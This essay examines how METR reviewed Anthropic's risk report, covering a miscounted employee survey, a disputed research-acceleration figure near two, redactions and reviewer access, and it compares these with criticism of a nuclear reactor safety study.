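In its February report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace entry-level researchers. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was inaccurate. Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 out of 16. METR learned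 this from private correspondence and expected Anthropic to fix the wording.

That was a small mistake, but the survey had a larger flaw. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could soon do the job, all 16 would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported unanimous agreement. METR could not conclude from answers of "less than 50 percent" that the probability was "very low". It recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 percent", or letting people write any percentage.

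METR accepted the rating anyway, partly because its own tests had shown the model's limits and nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research. That evidence existed because Anthropic had already released the model, so the review was useful for judging the report but came too late to affect the release.

The August dispute was closer to a dispute about a number. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the comparison was with the speed of the work without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the acceleration might plausibly exceed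 two overall. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

A gap of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

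METR could reach this view because Anthropic had given it unusual access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. For an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Reviewers who see only a report can find a gap in its reasoning, but they could not have discovered a miscounted survey.

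METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, most of the team judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The two organisations also measured slightly different things. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress, whatever its cause, with its earlier progress, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If so, AI had multiplied progress by about 1.8 since the earlier period, which is compatible with Anthropic's "not yet". But AI had already helped somewhat in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. Someone who saw only "less than two" and "about two"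 couldn't tell how much of the difference was real.

Outsiders can't check much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair concern, particularly for people who think AI is already advancing too fast. But the redactions mean that the public has replaced some of its trust in Anthropic with trust in METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company to see the rest.

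Anthropic did change its public position. Early in November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. METR may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic attributed the decision to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to its observations of current models.

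### What a critic needs

In all these disputes, critics had the most success with claims specific enough to be shown wrong. METR showed that "none of the participants" was inaccurate, and Lewis and colleagues showed that a margin of error was too narrow, but no review overturned the ratings "low" and "very low". This supports Collman and colleagues' argument that companies should state their beliefs where others can critique them, but it doesn't show that the belief has to be a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's claims about its survey and its speed of research were inputs to the argument, and METR could compare them with records. METR had no records to compare with a probability of catastrophe. If Anthropic had published one, METR might have been unable to correct it, just as Lewis and colleagues were unable to correct the chance of a core melt.

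A number by itself gives critics only a definite claim, and they also need to see how it was calculated. The reactor study included its workings at great length, yet Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable" because a reader could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end. They thought this had impaired peer review, which suggests that a legal duty to publish assumptions could fail even if companies obeyed it. In Anthropic's case, METR needed the private version of the report to calculate the figure of 1.97.

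A published risk number can attract critics but gives them no right to see the evidence behind it, so competent reviewers also need to be given access. Lewis thanked the NRC for never trying to influence his group. Anthropic also cooperated with METR, but it could refuse requests, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict then reviewed the person's work.

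These cases are also famous, which probably makes correction look more common than it is. Udall wrote to the NRC because the summary of WASH-1400 had become important in the debate over nuclear power. If a company filed a risk estimate that no politician or journalist noticed, an error in it could go uncorrected indefinitely.

Good criticism can still come too late, and there is less time for it with AI than there was with reactors. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, sixteen weeks earlier, which is much faster than the NRC's three years. But if Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate before the public could read that its August report had probably understated how fast the models were improving.
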